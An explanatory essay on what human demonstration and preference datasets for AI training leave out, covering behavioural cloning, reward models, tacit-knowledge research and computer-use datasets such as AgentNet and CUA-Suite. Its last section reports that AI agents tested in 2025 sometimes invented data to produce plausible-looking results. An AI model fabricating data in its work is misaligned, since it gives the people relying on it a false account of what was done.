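# What human demonstration and feedback datasets leave out

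## What do these datasets record, and what can be missing?

Human demonstration and feedback datasets record people doing tasks and judging results, and AI developers use them to train their systems. A developer usually starts by training a model on a very large body of text and images, much of it from the public internet. That model can already continue a sentence or describe a picture. The developer then trains it to imitate the people recorded in the datasets, which might contain the answer a lawyer would give, the clicks that produce a finished spreadsheet, or the path of a hand guiding a robot arm.

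Such a record shows what the person did, but usually much less about why they did it, such as what they had seen and heard, what they already knew, and which options they considered and rejected. Some of these omissions are harmless, while others lead the model to learn the wrong lesson. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the records contain and how training uses them.

### Demonstrations, labels and trajectories

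A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, kept as an example for a model to copy. Often the record is only text. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes Katya, whom the data company Mercor hired to write prompts for a chatbot, then an ideal response to each, then the criteria an ideal response should meet. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Other demonstrations are real work from earlier jobs. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload files such as code and presentations, along with the original request behind each one, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report.

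An annotation is a judgement that a person attaches to something that already exists, such as a tag on an image or a score for an essay. For language models, the important kind is the preference label, a person's record of which of two or more outputs is better. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into misbehaving) among the jobs the company gives to workers on data work platforms. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic may also train on the chats and coding sessions of users who send feedback or otherwise permit it, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

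A trajectory is a demonstration, or a model's own attempt at a task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. Developers need trajectories for agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step, for instance by operating a computer. One public dataset, from *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contains 22,625 desktop tasks averaging 18.6 steps. Annotators recruited through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies worked on their own computers while a background program captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. They also supplied an instruction describing the overall goal.

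Employers can collect trajectories from their own staff. In April, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta was installing software to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta later suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) noted that Meta had not said whether any of the data was used to train a model.

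The categories overlap. A recording of someone using a computer is both a demonstration and a trajectory, and a model's run has an annotation once someone scores it.

Many of the people who make these records are contractors, and in 2026 a lot of them are highly qualified. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers between these workers and developers like OpenAI and Meta. Mercor has a network of more than 5 million experts. Investors valued it at $20 billion in November, and one of its chief executives put its annualized revenue above $2 billion in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026).

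Pay for professionals who train AI models varies widely. Technical.ly's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) gives the going rate as $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. But in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, platforms' median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour on 4 December.

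Some buyers in China pay by the record. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reported quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single trajectory of user behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for workplace data that includes the complete process. Fuller records therefore already carry a premium, but the extra detail mostly covers what people did rather than why.

### How training uses the records

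Training on these records produces a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network. For a chatbot, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is the next fragment of text. For an agent using a computer, the observation might be a screenshot and the action a click at particular coordinates.

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict the recorded person's next action from a fixed dataset. The training program feeds in the record up to some step, and the network gives each possible next action a probability. The program then adjusts the network slightly, so that the action the person really took becomes more probable. After a great many repetitions the policy acts much as the people in the data did. Wang and colleagues write a trajectory as an instruction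 I followed by pairs of a computer state s and an action a. The policy has to learn

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

which is the probability of the person's action at step i, given the instruction and everything in the record up to that moment. Developers do the same thing with written answers, where the usual name is instruction fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as adapting a language model to the format of question and answer.

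This procedure doesn't check whether an action was wise. The policy can use only the information to the right of the bar. If the person acted on information that isn't there, training still pushes the policy to predict the action from whatever is there.

Preference labels need a different route, because a label holds a verdict on two answers and no better answer to imitate. Developers therefore train a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score outputs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Annotators see a query x and two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from pairwise contests, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

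P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The next step is reinforcement learning, which is learning from scores instead of examples. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

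The formula includes the question and the two answers, but nothing about the annotator. If one person picks the shorter answer because it would fit on a hospital leaflet, and another picks it because it's late on a Friday, they produce the same label.

Scores can come from sources other than preference labels. In programming, a computer can run the code to test whether it works. Most professional work has no such test, and ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the Verge feature, describes AI companies spending billions of dollars on professionals who write down in detail what good work in their field looks like. Katya's criteria were one example.

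### An invoice and a phone call

Hidden context is anything that influenced a person's action or judgement but is missing from the record. Even half a minute of clicking can involve a lot of it, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose that Maria, a contractor, does the books for a firm that sells doors, and has agreed to let a data company record her screen. On Monday a customer phones her to complain that two of the twelve oak doors in a delivery arrived cracked. On Tuesday she opens the draft invoice, changes twelve doors to ten, and sends it. The dataset receives an instruction in Maria's words, "Correct invoice 2214 and send it to the customer", and this trajectory:

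| Step | On the screen before the action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of draft invoices | Click invoice 2214 |
| 2 | 12 oak doors at £180 each, total £2,160 | Double-click the quantity |
| 3 | The quantity, 12, highlighted | Type 10 |
| 4 | 10 oak doors at £180 each, total £1,800 | Click "Save" |
| 5 | Saved invoice | Click "Send" |
| 6 | Message confirming that the invoice has gone | End the task: success |

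Nothing in the table is false, and a reviewer would probably pass it. It just gives no reason for the 10.

The most obvious gap is in what Maria perceived. She heard the customer describe the cracks in a phone call the day before the recording began, on a phone the data company wasn't recording, so a better screen recorder wouldn't have captured the description.

The dataset can also leave out what she already knew. She didn't ask for photographs because she knew this customer had ordered from the firm for years and didn't invent damage. She could have written that down if anyone had asked. Other things she knows may be harder to record because they are tacit knowledge, which shows in what people do but which they have not put, or cannot put, into words.

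Her goals, instructions and constraints are mostly missing too. The instruction line gives the task but not the firm's rule that she may take up to £500 off a bill without asking the owner. OpenAI keeps some of this kind of context by collecting the original request along with the finished file. In Katya's case, the data left out the purpose of the project, and even she didn't know what it was. Workers in that position have to guess what their answers are for, and the dataset doesn't record their guesses.

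Maria's reasoning did not appear on the screen. Two doors at £180 each come to £360, which is under £500, so she didn't need to ring the owner. The carrier might be liable for the cracks, but a claim would take weeks, and she saw no reason to make the customer wait for it.

The record contains almost no trace of the options she rejected or the mistakes she avoided. She considered sending two replacement doors but decided against it because the next delivery from the factory was a month away. She also took care not to change the unit price, because the software carries a changed price over to the customer's next order. The record shows only that the price stayed at £180, as it would have if she had never thought of this risk.

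The record also leaves out what happened afterwards. "Success" in the last row means only that Maria had finished. Three weeks later, the firm's accountant finds a delivery note for twelve doors and an invoice for ten, with no explanation on either, and spends a morning looking into it. One line in the notes field would have prevented that, but the trajectory stays in the dataset as a good example.

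These six kinds overlap. For example, the phone call was something Maria heard, and it also changed what she was trying to do. They are kept apart here because they call for different ways of collecting data. Recording her phone would have captured the customer's complaint but missed the price she was careful not to touch. An interview on Tuesday afternoon might have brought up the price, but nobody could have learned about the accountant's morning without going back three weeks later.

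### When an omission does harm

Most of what Maria's record leaves out doesn't matter. Leaving out a detail does harm when the detail influenced the action, nobody can infer it from the rest of the record, and it will vary when the model is in use.

If the radio was on while she worked, it had no influence on the invoice, so nothing is lost by leaving it out of the dataset. Her multiplication did influence her, but a model can redo it from the price and both quantities, which are on the screen.

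The £500 rule is a harder case. It influenced Maria but appears nowhere in this trajectory. If the model only ever works for this firm, and the firm never changes the rule, the omission probably does little damage, because a policy that copies Maria closely will make reductions of about the same size as hers. But if the developer sells the same model to a firm with a £100 limit, the omission starts to matter.

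The phone call meets all three conditions. It caused the change, it can't be inferred from the screen, and the next customer will phone about something else or won't phone at all.

The same gap in a recording can be harmless in one product and harmful in another, because whether a fact will vary depends on where the developer deploys the model. The people designing the collection may not know that yet, and nobody tells contractors like Katya. Whether anyone can infer a missing fact depends on the rest of the dataset. A thousand of Maria's invoices would suggest that her reductions never go above £500, but they wouldn't show which customers had called.

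A large model trained on millions of business emails can infer afterward why Maria might have cut a quantity just before sending an invoice, with damaged goods as a likely reason. But it can't tell from tomorrow's invoice for twelve doors whether anyone has phoned. It would need access to the firm's calls or training to check with someone, and a demonstration in which Maria types 10 without a word contains no example of either.

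## Why can experts not simply say what they know?

If someone had asked Maria why she typed 10, she would have told them about the phone call. Asking experts for the reasons missing from a record works for much of what they know, but less well for things they have stopped noticing. There may also be things they couldn't put into words at all. Interviews are expensive, so a dataset designer needs some idea of when they will help and when the money would be better spent on sensors or more examples.

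### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among a million strangers but usually can't say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's remark is ambiguous. It could mean that people can't put everything they know into words at once, though they could do so for any particular piece, or that some pieces can never be put into words.

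The sociologist Harry Collins has been distinguishing these possibilities since the early 1970s. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unsaid because of the relationship between the people involved. One of them may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other needs to hear. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the second case "mismatched saliences".

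Collins's best-known case is a new high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he tracked down seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Much had been written about the device, but he met nobody who had got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a source laboratory, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Secrecy explains part of this. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

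The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that comparing notes would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

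Relational knowledge is the easiest kind to add to a dataset, because a collector only has to ask the right question. A more detailed recording may not help much. A film of careful machining would only have strengthened the belief that care was essential. A second laboratory showed that it wasn't by doing the job badly and still succeeding. Recording several people doing the same task provides some of this evidence, because details that vary without affecting the result probably don't matter.

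Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do and their owners can't describe, like balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out a formula for that. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α, at speed v, should steer into the fall along a curve with a radius r that follows

r ∝ v² / α

At twice the speed, a rider's curve should be four times as wide, and at twice the tilt it should be half as wide. Nobody rides by doing this calculation, although a robot with fast enough reactions might. So an outsider can state what the rider can't, and instruments can record it without the rider's explanation, provided they measure the right quantities, including touch and force, which are hard to measure.

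Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals pick it up by living in that group. The rules of a language are the standard example. Cycling involves some too, such as knowing how to behave in traffic. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on what the people around the baker accept. Collins doesn't think anyone can yet foresee how to spell such knowledge out, though he allows that some genius might manage it.

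No recording of a single baker would capture that standard, because it changes and is only partly the baker's own. Records from many people come closer. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that training neural networks on the internet is much more like human socialisation than what earlier AI programs went through, but he objects that the networks start with written text and skip what children learn at home.

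In practice the kinds come mixed together, as they did when physicists in Glasgow tried to repeat a Russian measurement. For about twenty years a Moscow team had reported that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how slowly a struck object stops ringing, and designers of gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. Nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group got a high reading in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague.

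Some of what the visitor taught them was easy to film or describe. He did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which he greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Nobody could state how much grease was enough, but one Glasgow experimenter had learned to judge it by the look of the band the greased thread left on the crystal.

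The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main lesson was patience. The group would have accepted a number after several runs gave the same answer, but the Russian went on for days, making tiny changes. A dataset containing only the final, successful run would omit this lesson. Collins suggested that scientists publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. Someone collecting demonstrations could record the same counts with almost no extra effort, or could keep the failed attempts.

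### What practice hides

Collins's scheme doesn't explain why people who learned a procedure step by step from words later can't describe it. Research on expertise usually attributes this to automation. A beginner consciously remembers facts and instructions and works through them in order. Over years of practice, the separate steps merge into a skill that is much faster and mostly unconscious. Skilled typists, for example, slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned by. Automation affects decisions as well as movements, so a surgeon may no longer notice deciding how hard it is safe to push.

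If this is right, experts will leave things out even when they are trying not to. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) tested this on three colorectal surgeons known as outstanding teachers. The researchers filmed each surgeon teaching a colonoscopy to a junior resident, and told them to think aloud and describe every step and decision. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and added anything they thought they had missed. The lead researcher then reviewed the videos and questioned each surgeon in detail. From these interviews the team drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decision points.

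The surgeons mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps while teaching. They explained how to carry out only 50%, 30% and 26% of them, and stated 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

The same university later repeated the exercise with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. According to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), the researchers filmed three experts teaching it, interviewed them, and recruited three more surgeons to help produce a reference list of 46 entries.

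| Part of the list | Entries | Left out while teaching, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts said how to do an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of the full list of steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer began to prompt them. Prompting recovered about eleven more steps per expert, but each expert still left out about fifteen.

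These interviews are a form of cognitive task analysis, which uses structured observation and interviews to draw out the decisions and cues behind expert performance. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the usual methods: watching experts work, having them think aloud (how accurately they do this is a separate question), prompting their memory with probe questions, and reviewing critical incidents. For another study of the cricothyrotomy, *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the equipment, the steps, when to operate and when not to, and the alternatives at each decision. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six write-ups into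 one document and sent it round again.

Drawing out what experts know is slow. Sullivan and colleagues put the work at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise, even with trained analysts.

### How far to trust the omission figures

The general finding that experts leave a lot out is more credible than the exact percentages. The two omission studies cover six surgeons' lessons at one university. The cricothyrotomy list has only five decisions, so each one changes an expert's score by 20 percentage points. The colonoscopy paper lists 14 decisions in the text but 16 in the appendix.

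A more awkward problem is that the researchers built their reference lists from interviews, then used those lists to show that interviews recover more than teaching does. A step counts as an omission if it came up under questioning, whether or not the resident needed to hear it. For example, the first item on the colonoscopy checklist is "Obtain informed consent", which a surgeon could reasonably leave out when the patient is already on the table. The method can also understate the gap, because a step that none of the surgeons could put into words never reached the list.

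Residents could see many of the actions that the surgeons didn't describe, and a camera could have recorded them. The 13% figure for explaining how to do an action is therefore less worrying for a video dataset than for a lecture, at least for movements in plain view. The missing decisions are a bigger worry, because video doesn't show when a surgeon considers a different incision and rejects it.

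*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) also cites work from various domains in which experts often omit critical information about their judgements, analysis and decisions. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), a later and larger interview study, used video clips to prompt the memories of nine experts in heart bypass operations, including anaesthesiologists and the perfusionists who run the heart-lung machine, and compiled 137 distinct thought processes. The study aimed to produce an inventory, so it offers little evidence of how large a share experts leave out when nobody prompts them.

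A better check is whether the extra material helps people learn. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to the usual cricothyrotomy lesson or to one based on their interviews with surgeons. Five surgeons who didn't know which lesson each trainee had received then watched the trainees operate on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 points out of 19, against 15.14 for the others, a difference of about one standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test. This fits the idea that the interviews added detail about carrying out the procedure, which a written test might not measure. But the 19 points came from the same interviews as the lesson, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught it, so the practical test favoured the interview-based group to some extent.

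OrthoEvidence's *Cognitive Task Analysis improves understanding of femoral IM nailing* summarises a 2018 trial of a different operation, in which 22 medical students learned how surgeons fix a broken thigh bone with a metal rod. Students given the interview-based material again did better than those given a standard manual. *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* (Clark, 2014) puts the average gain in learning across healthcare teaching at 45% over other methods of task analysis. That figure may well be too high, since Clark advocates the method and co-wrote several of the studies above. The trials give decent evidence that a good interviewer can draw out useful knowledge that experts had not volunteered, and that other people can learn from it.

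### Cloning as a way round the expert's silence

AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when many of them were building expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement with handwritten rules. They got the rules by interviewing specialists, but interviews about skills like flying a plane gave them little they could use.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, and his colleagues tried learning from records of what experts did instead of asking them to explain their skills. Michie and Camacho (1994) observe in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* that people with real-time control skills ordinarily can't explain them. But given enough records of the situations an expert faced and what the expert did, a learning program could write rules that produced similar behaviour. Researchers tried this first on balancing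 a pole and then in flight simulators. They called the resulting programs clones, which is where behavioural cloning gets its name.

In the best-known experiment, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log every movement of the controls (*Learning to Fly*, 1992). According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, and produced about 90,000 logged events. Each event recorded the action and the plane's speed, height, position and angles. Because the pilots flew differently, a program turned each pilot's log into a separate set of decision trees, one for each of four controls in each of the flight's seven stages.

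One pilot's take-off rule came out roughly like this: once the plane is moving, pull back hard on the stick until the nose is 4 degrees up, then stop. A built-in delay means the nose keeps rising to about 11 degrees, close to where the pilot usually had it. It's hard to imagine any pilot giving that rule in an interview.

The clones flew very smoothly, in some respects better than the people they copied. Human logs contain many slips and corrections that follow lapses of attention, and the program tended to discard these because they had no pattern. Bain and Sammut call this the clean-up effect.

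The program could not recover the purpose of the pilot's actions. Its rules went straight from situation to action without representing a goal, and a clone could fail completely when the plane got into a situation outside the recorded flights. The researchers had supplied the purposes themselves by dividing the flight into stages and writing the code that switched between them. The rules were also often long and hard to read, which was disappointing for anyone hoping to find the pilot's knowledge written out.

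Even the log showed only what the pilot did, not what had prompted each action. A pilot takes at least a second to react to something sudden, and often acts in anticipation of what the plane is about to do, so as Bain and Sammut write, "there is no way of knowing" what prompted a particular action. They worked around this by pairing each action with the state of the plane a little earlier.

Later work restored some of the missing structure. Copying actions directly often gave brittle results, so Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, had one program learn the path the operator steered and another learn how the machine responded. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, learned the goals separately from the skill of reaching them, and their clones could reuse what they had learned on a route with new manoeuvres. Compensating for the pilots' reaction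 times and anticipation improved performance further. Stirling went back to asking experts. In his method, an expert gives a number between 0 and 1 for how directly each control affects each goal, and a program works out a controller from those numbers. The resulting controller could cope even when one of the controls failed.

Cloning worked as well as it did partly because it started from a flight simulator's log, which contains nearly everything a pilot in the simulator can react to. It therefore matters little that the pilot doesn't explain how they react. The recording of Maria's screen, by contrast, left out the phone call she was reacting to.

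### Unsaid or unsayable?

Researchers still disagree about how much of what experts leave out could be put into words, but there is a good case that much of it could. Many of the laser builders' secrets came out over the telephone, and the surgeons described half again as many steps when prompted. Collins writes that there is "little in the way of 'cannot' about" relational knowledge. Zwart, in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, questions Collins's definition of this category and his name for it, but nobody seems to doubt that a lot of knowledge goes unsaid for ordinary reasons.

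*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* describes how early lasers worked only if one of the electrical leads was short. Builders who copied an existing design got this right without knowing that it mattered. Because nobody knew it, even tacitly, the most skilful interviewer could not have learned it from them, but a photograph would have shown the short lead. Demonstrations have an advantage over interviews because they can also contain important details that the demonstrator doesn't know about.

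Collins still holds that the collective part can't be stated, at least for the foreseeable future. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates this with a survey in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a paper attacking their whole method of detection. The paper was by a physics professor and looked entirely professional, but the physicists declined to take it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper and the journal kept citing the same small circle, and the paper read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists build up this kind of judgement mostly by talking to each other, and that language models miss this talk because they learn from what people write down.

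The example is weaker than they suggest. The physicists themselves gave seven of the eight reasons on the list when Collins asked. They could not give a threshold, such as how much self-citation is too much, but a model might still learn one from a few thousand verdicts if the record included the papers and what the physicists knew about the authors. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* goes further and disputes the need for a collective kind of tacit knowledge, arguing that people's capacities for understanding and interpreting one another can explain the same things.

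For an AI developer it may not matter much who is right, since learning from examples doesn't require anyone to state what they know. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM, agrees that this is why the method succeeded with faces and voices, where people have no conscious theory to hand over. But he objects that developers then began using it for everything, including things that people know explicitly and would gladly explain. He has heard of companies converting their written procedures into training data so that a network can learn the procedures from it. He compares this to an employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

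Kambhampati concedes that combining learning with stated knowledge in a principled way is an open problem. Language models have made it easier in practice, because people can give them rules in plain English. Maria can state her £500 limit in one sentence, so collecting a thousand invoices in the hope that a model infers it would be wasteful. If she can also tell when a customer on the phone is exaggerating, she may not be able to explain how, and recordings of her calls would be more useful than another interview.

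## What is lost when computer work is recorded?

Office work is harder to record than a flight simulator session, because much of it happens on the phone, on paper or on a colleague's screen. Dataset builders then discard much of what they do record, usually for sensible reasons. Most commercial datasets come with little information about these losses. AgentNet, the public set of 22,625 desktop tasks described in *OPENCUA*, is an exception, because Wang and colleagues published details of nearly every stage of the process, including its cost.

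### From recruitment to training in AgentNet

The recordings came from 634 part-time annotators. Students supplied 42% of the uploads, four annotation companies 53%, and Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, the other 5%. The 294 workers on Prolific averaged about four tasks each, while 30 people at one company averaged 167. Native Chinese speakers made about 86% of the recordings, but the researchers required goals in English and asked for English settings and software where possible. As a result, many annotators weren't using a computer the way they normally would.

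Annotation cost about $20,000 in total, or about 90 cents a task. The cheapest trajectories in Huxiu's report on the Chinese market cost more than 150 times as much. Annotators completed roughly ten tasks an hour, which comes to about $9 an hour, and few practising accountants would work for that. Wang and colleagues concede that their annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. The dataset also leaves out everyone who read the consent form and declined, which the researchers accept as a consequence of asking for consent properly.

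The researchers listed about 200 popular applications and websites and capped the number of tasks for each. Annotators picked from the list and could take ideas from YouTube tutorials. The researchers wanted varied, complex tasks, so they asked for more than 15 steps and rejected any task with fewer than five. Maria's invoice correction, at six steps, would have barely met the minimum. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 12.9% of the finished tasks as needing professional knowledge and 30.6% as using more than one application or website. A list of software covers menus well, but it doesn't reproduce anyone's working week, since a bookkeeper, for example, may spend most of hers in the same three windows.

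Besides screen video and mouse and keyboard signals, the recording program captures the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, fields and labels that software provides for screen readers. The tree can show that Maria clicked a field called "Quantity", whereas the mouse log has only coordinates.

Annotators can look through everything before they upload it. Reviewers and GPT-4o then check for private information, and the team rejects any task that contains it. A real invoice often includes a customer's name, address and bank details, so the team would probably reject Maria's. The rule protects people, but it also pushes the dataset towards documents that nobody needs for real work.

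Wang and colleagues' software then compresses the recording, because one task can produce thousands of low-level signals, which they consider too dense to train on efficiently. It joins key presses into strings of text, merges scrolls, and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. This is mostly harmless, but suppose Maria's pointer had stopped over the unit price for two seconds before moving to the quantity. That pause would be the only trace of the mistake she avoided, and compression would delete it. Most pauses disappear too. The format has an action for waiting a few seconds, but it doesn't store how long someone looked at a number before changing it.

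Each remaining action needs a picture of the screen as the person saw it. A frame from the moment of the click would reveal where to click, because the pointer would already be on the button. The software therefore starts from the moment the pointer began moving and searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. The flight simulator researchers made a similar adjustment for their pilots' reaction times. Anything that appeared between the chosen frames is lost, such as a tooltip that made the person change their mind.

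Annotators also write down the goal of each task, often vaguely, and a language model rewrites it to be more precise and to match the recording better. Maria's instruction was "Correct invoice 2214 and send it to the customer". A model that had seen her recording might turn this into "Change the quantity on invoice 2214 from 12 to 10, then save and send it". Training on the new version is easier because the policy no longer has to guess the 10. But the phone call is still missing, and it's now much harder to notice that anything is missing. One of the published examples asks the agent to "insert a table with 5 rows and 2 columns", which leaves nothing to find out. Real users will still give instructions like Maria's, so the annotator's wording would be worth keeping next to the model's.

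The last stage deals with mistakes. Earlier projects had required flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues let annotators make errors because a policy trained without them has no examples of how to recover. A model compares the screen before and after each step and flags steps that were wrong or redundant. Training skips the flagged steps, but the explanations for later steps can still refer to them, which is better than deleting the whole recording. However, the model might well flag a useful check as redundant. If Maria opens the delivery note, reads it and closes it again, the screen looks the same as it did before.

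The same model writes a reason for every step, as a substitute for the reasons nobody collected. That costs about 60 cents a task, or two-thirds of what the human demonstration cost.

### Keeping the video

Two related datasets show what changes when collectors keep more of the screen. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduced GroundCUA, a dataset built to teach a single skill, grounding, or finding the on-screen element that an instruction refers to. Workers at a data-labelling company thought up everyday tasks in 87 open-source applications and carried out more than 10,000 of them. The researchers kept about 56,000 screenshots, each taken just before an action. Workers then drew a box around every visible element in each screenshot and labelled it, producing 3.56 million boxes, or about 350 per task.

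The video from this project became the core of *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents about 55 hours of it at 30 frames a second, with every click, drag, scroll and keystroke timed to the millisecond. Nayak and colleagues object that sparse screenshots like AgentNet's omit the visual feedback between actions. Continuous video would preserve the two seconds Maria spent over the unit price. Their comparison table lists AgentNet as having no video, while AgentNet's own table lists some. The tables probably differ because Nayak and colleagues count only continuous recordings released with the dataset.

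The paper describes its data as a superset of what current training methods need. That's reasonable for what happens on screen, but the paper acknowledges that the recordings don't include people's reasons for their actions. It uses text generated by Claude to supply them, averaging 497 words per step.

Fifty-five hours divided among 10,000 tasks is about 20 seconds each. Yet each task took an average of 60 to 90 minutes of paid work, including quality checks, so nearly all of the labour must have gone into labelling and checking. Spending a few more minutes asking workers what they had considered would have added little to the cost. It might not have added much to the dataset either, since workers would have little to say about 20 seconds of a task they had made up themselves.

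Both papers describe the demonstrators as experts. The team had about 70 people, mostly in India and Latin America, with technical degrees and experience of data labelling. The 87 applications include accounting, music notation, mapping and 3D design software, and few of the team can have worked in all of these fields. Some demonstrators may therefore not have known how a professional would do the task, whereas the surgeons who left out half the steps did know them.

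Spending the money on boxes made sense. When Nayak and colleagues had people check 576 steps predicted by a version of OpenCUA, the model had chosen the right action 86% of the time but had found the right place in only 52% of the steps that needed a location. Models have since become much better at using a computer. The largest OpenCUA model completed 45% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard desktop benchmark. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the laboratory behind OpenCUA, reports 86.2%. As models get better at finding the button, missing reasons probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

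*Qwen-CUA* also describes a different way of collecting demonstrations. Annotators work on personalised desktops with their own files, history and preferences, and they complete whole workflows instead of isolated operations. The recordings are longer and include moves between applications, recovery from errors and a check of the final result. The annotators still don't give detailed reasons at each step, so a model adds them afterwards.

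Some smaller projects made other choices about what to keep. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a user demonstrates a workflow once, a model describes each action, and the user can correct the description. The software stores the user's edits separately from the model's text, so neither can overwrite the other. AgentNet's rewritten goals would benefit from the same separation. *Work2Skill* (2026) contains 350 recordings that average about a minute and a half. It excludes demonstrations that missed key operations or ended in the wrong state, as well as tasks that couldn't be completed. That makes sense for teaching skills, but it leaves no examples of a person recognising that a task can't be done.

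### Made-up tasks and real jobs

Ninety seconds is very short compared with most paid work. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers through the website Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks in areas like data analysis, writing and design. The freelancers could use any software they liked. An average recording contained 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after merging, compared with 18.6 in AgentNet. The two projects merge actions differently, so the ratio of about 50 to 1 is rough, but the difference is large.

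The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design work, which people did by clicking and looking at the result. They were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper than the freelancers, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. These were 2025 systems, so the exact figures are out of date. The difference in method still matters for data collection, because a recording of a person clicking through 200 cells may teach an agent a slow way to do something it could program in seconds. The person's judgement about whether the result looks right is more useful to copy, but harder to see in a recording.

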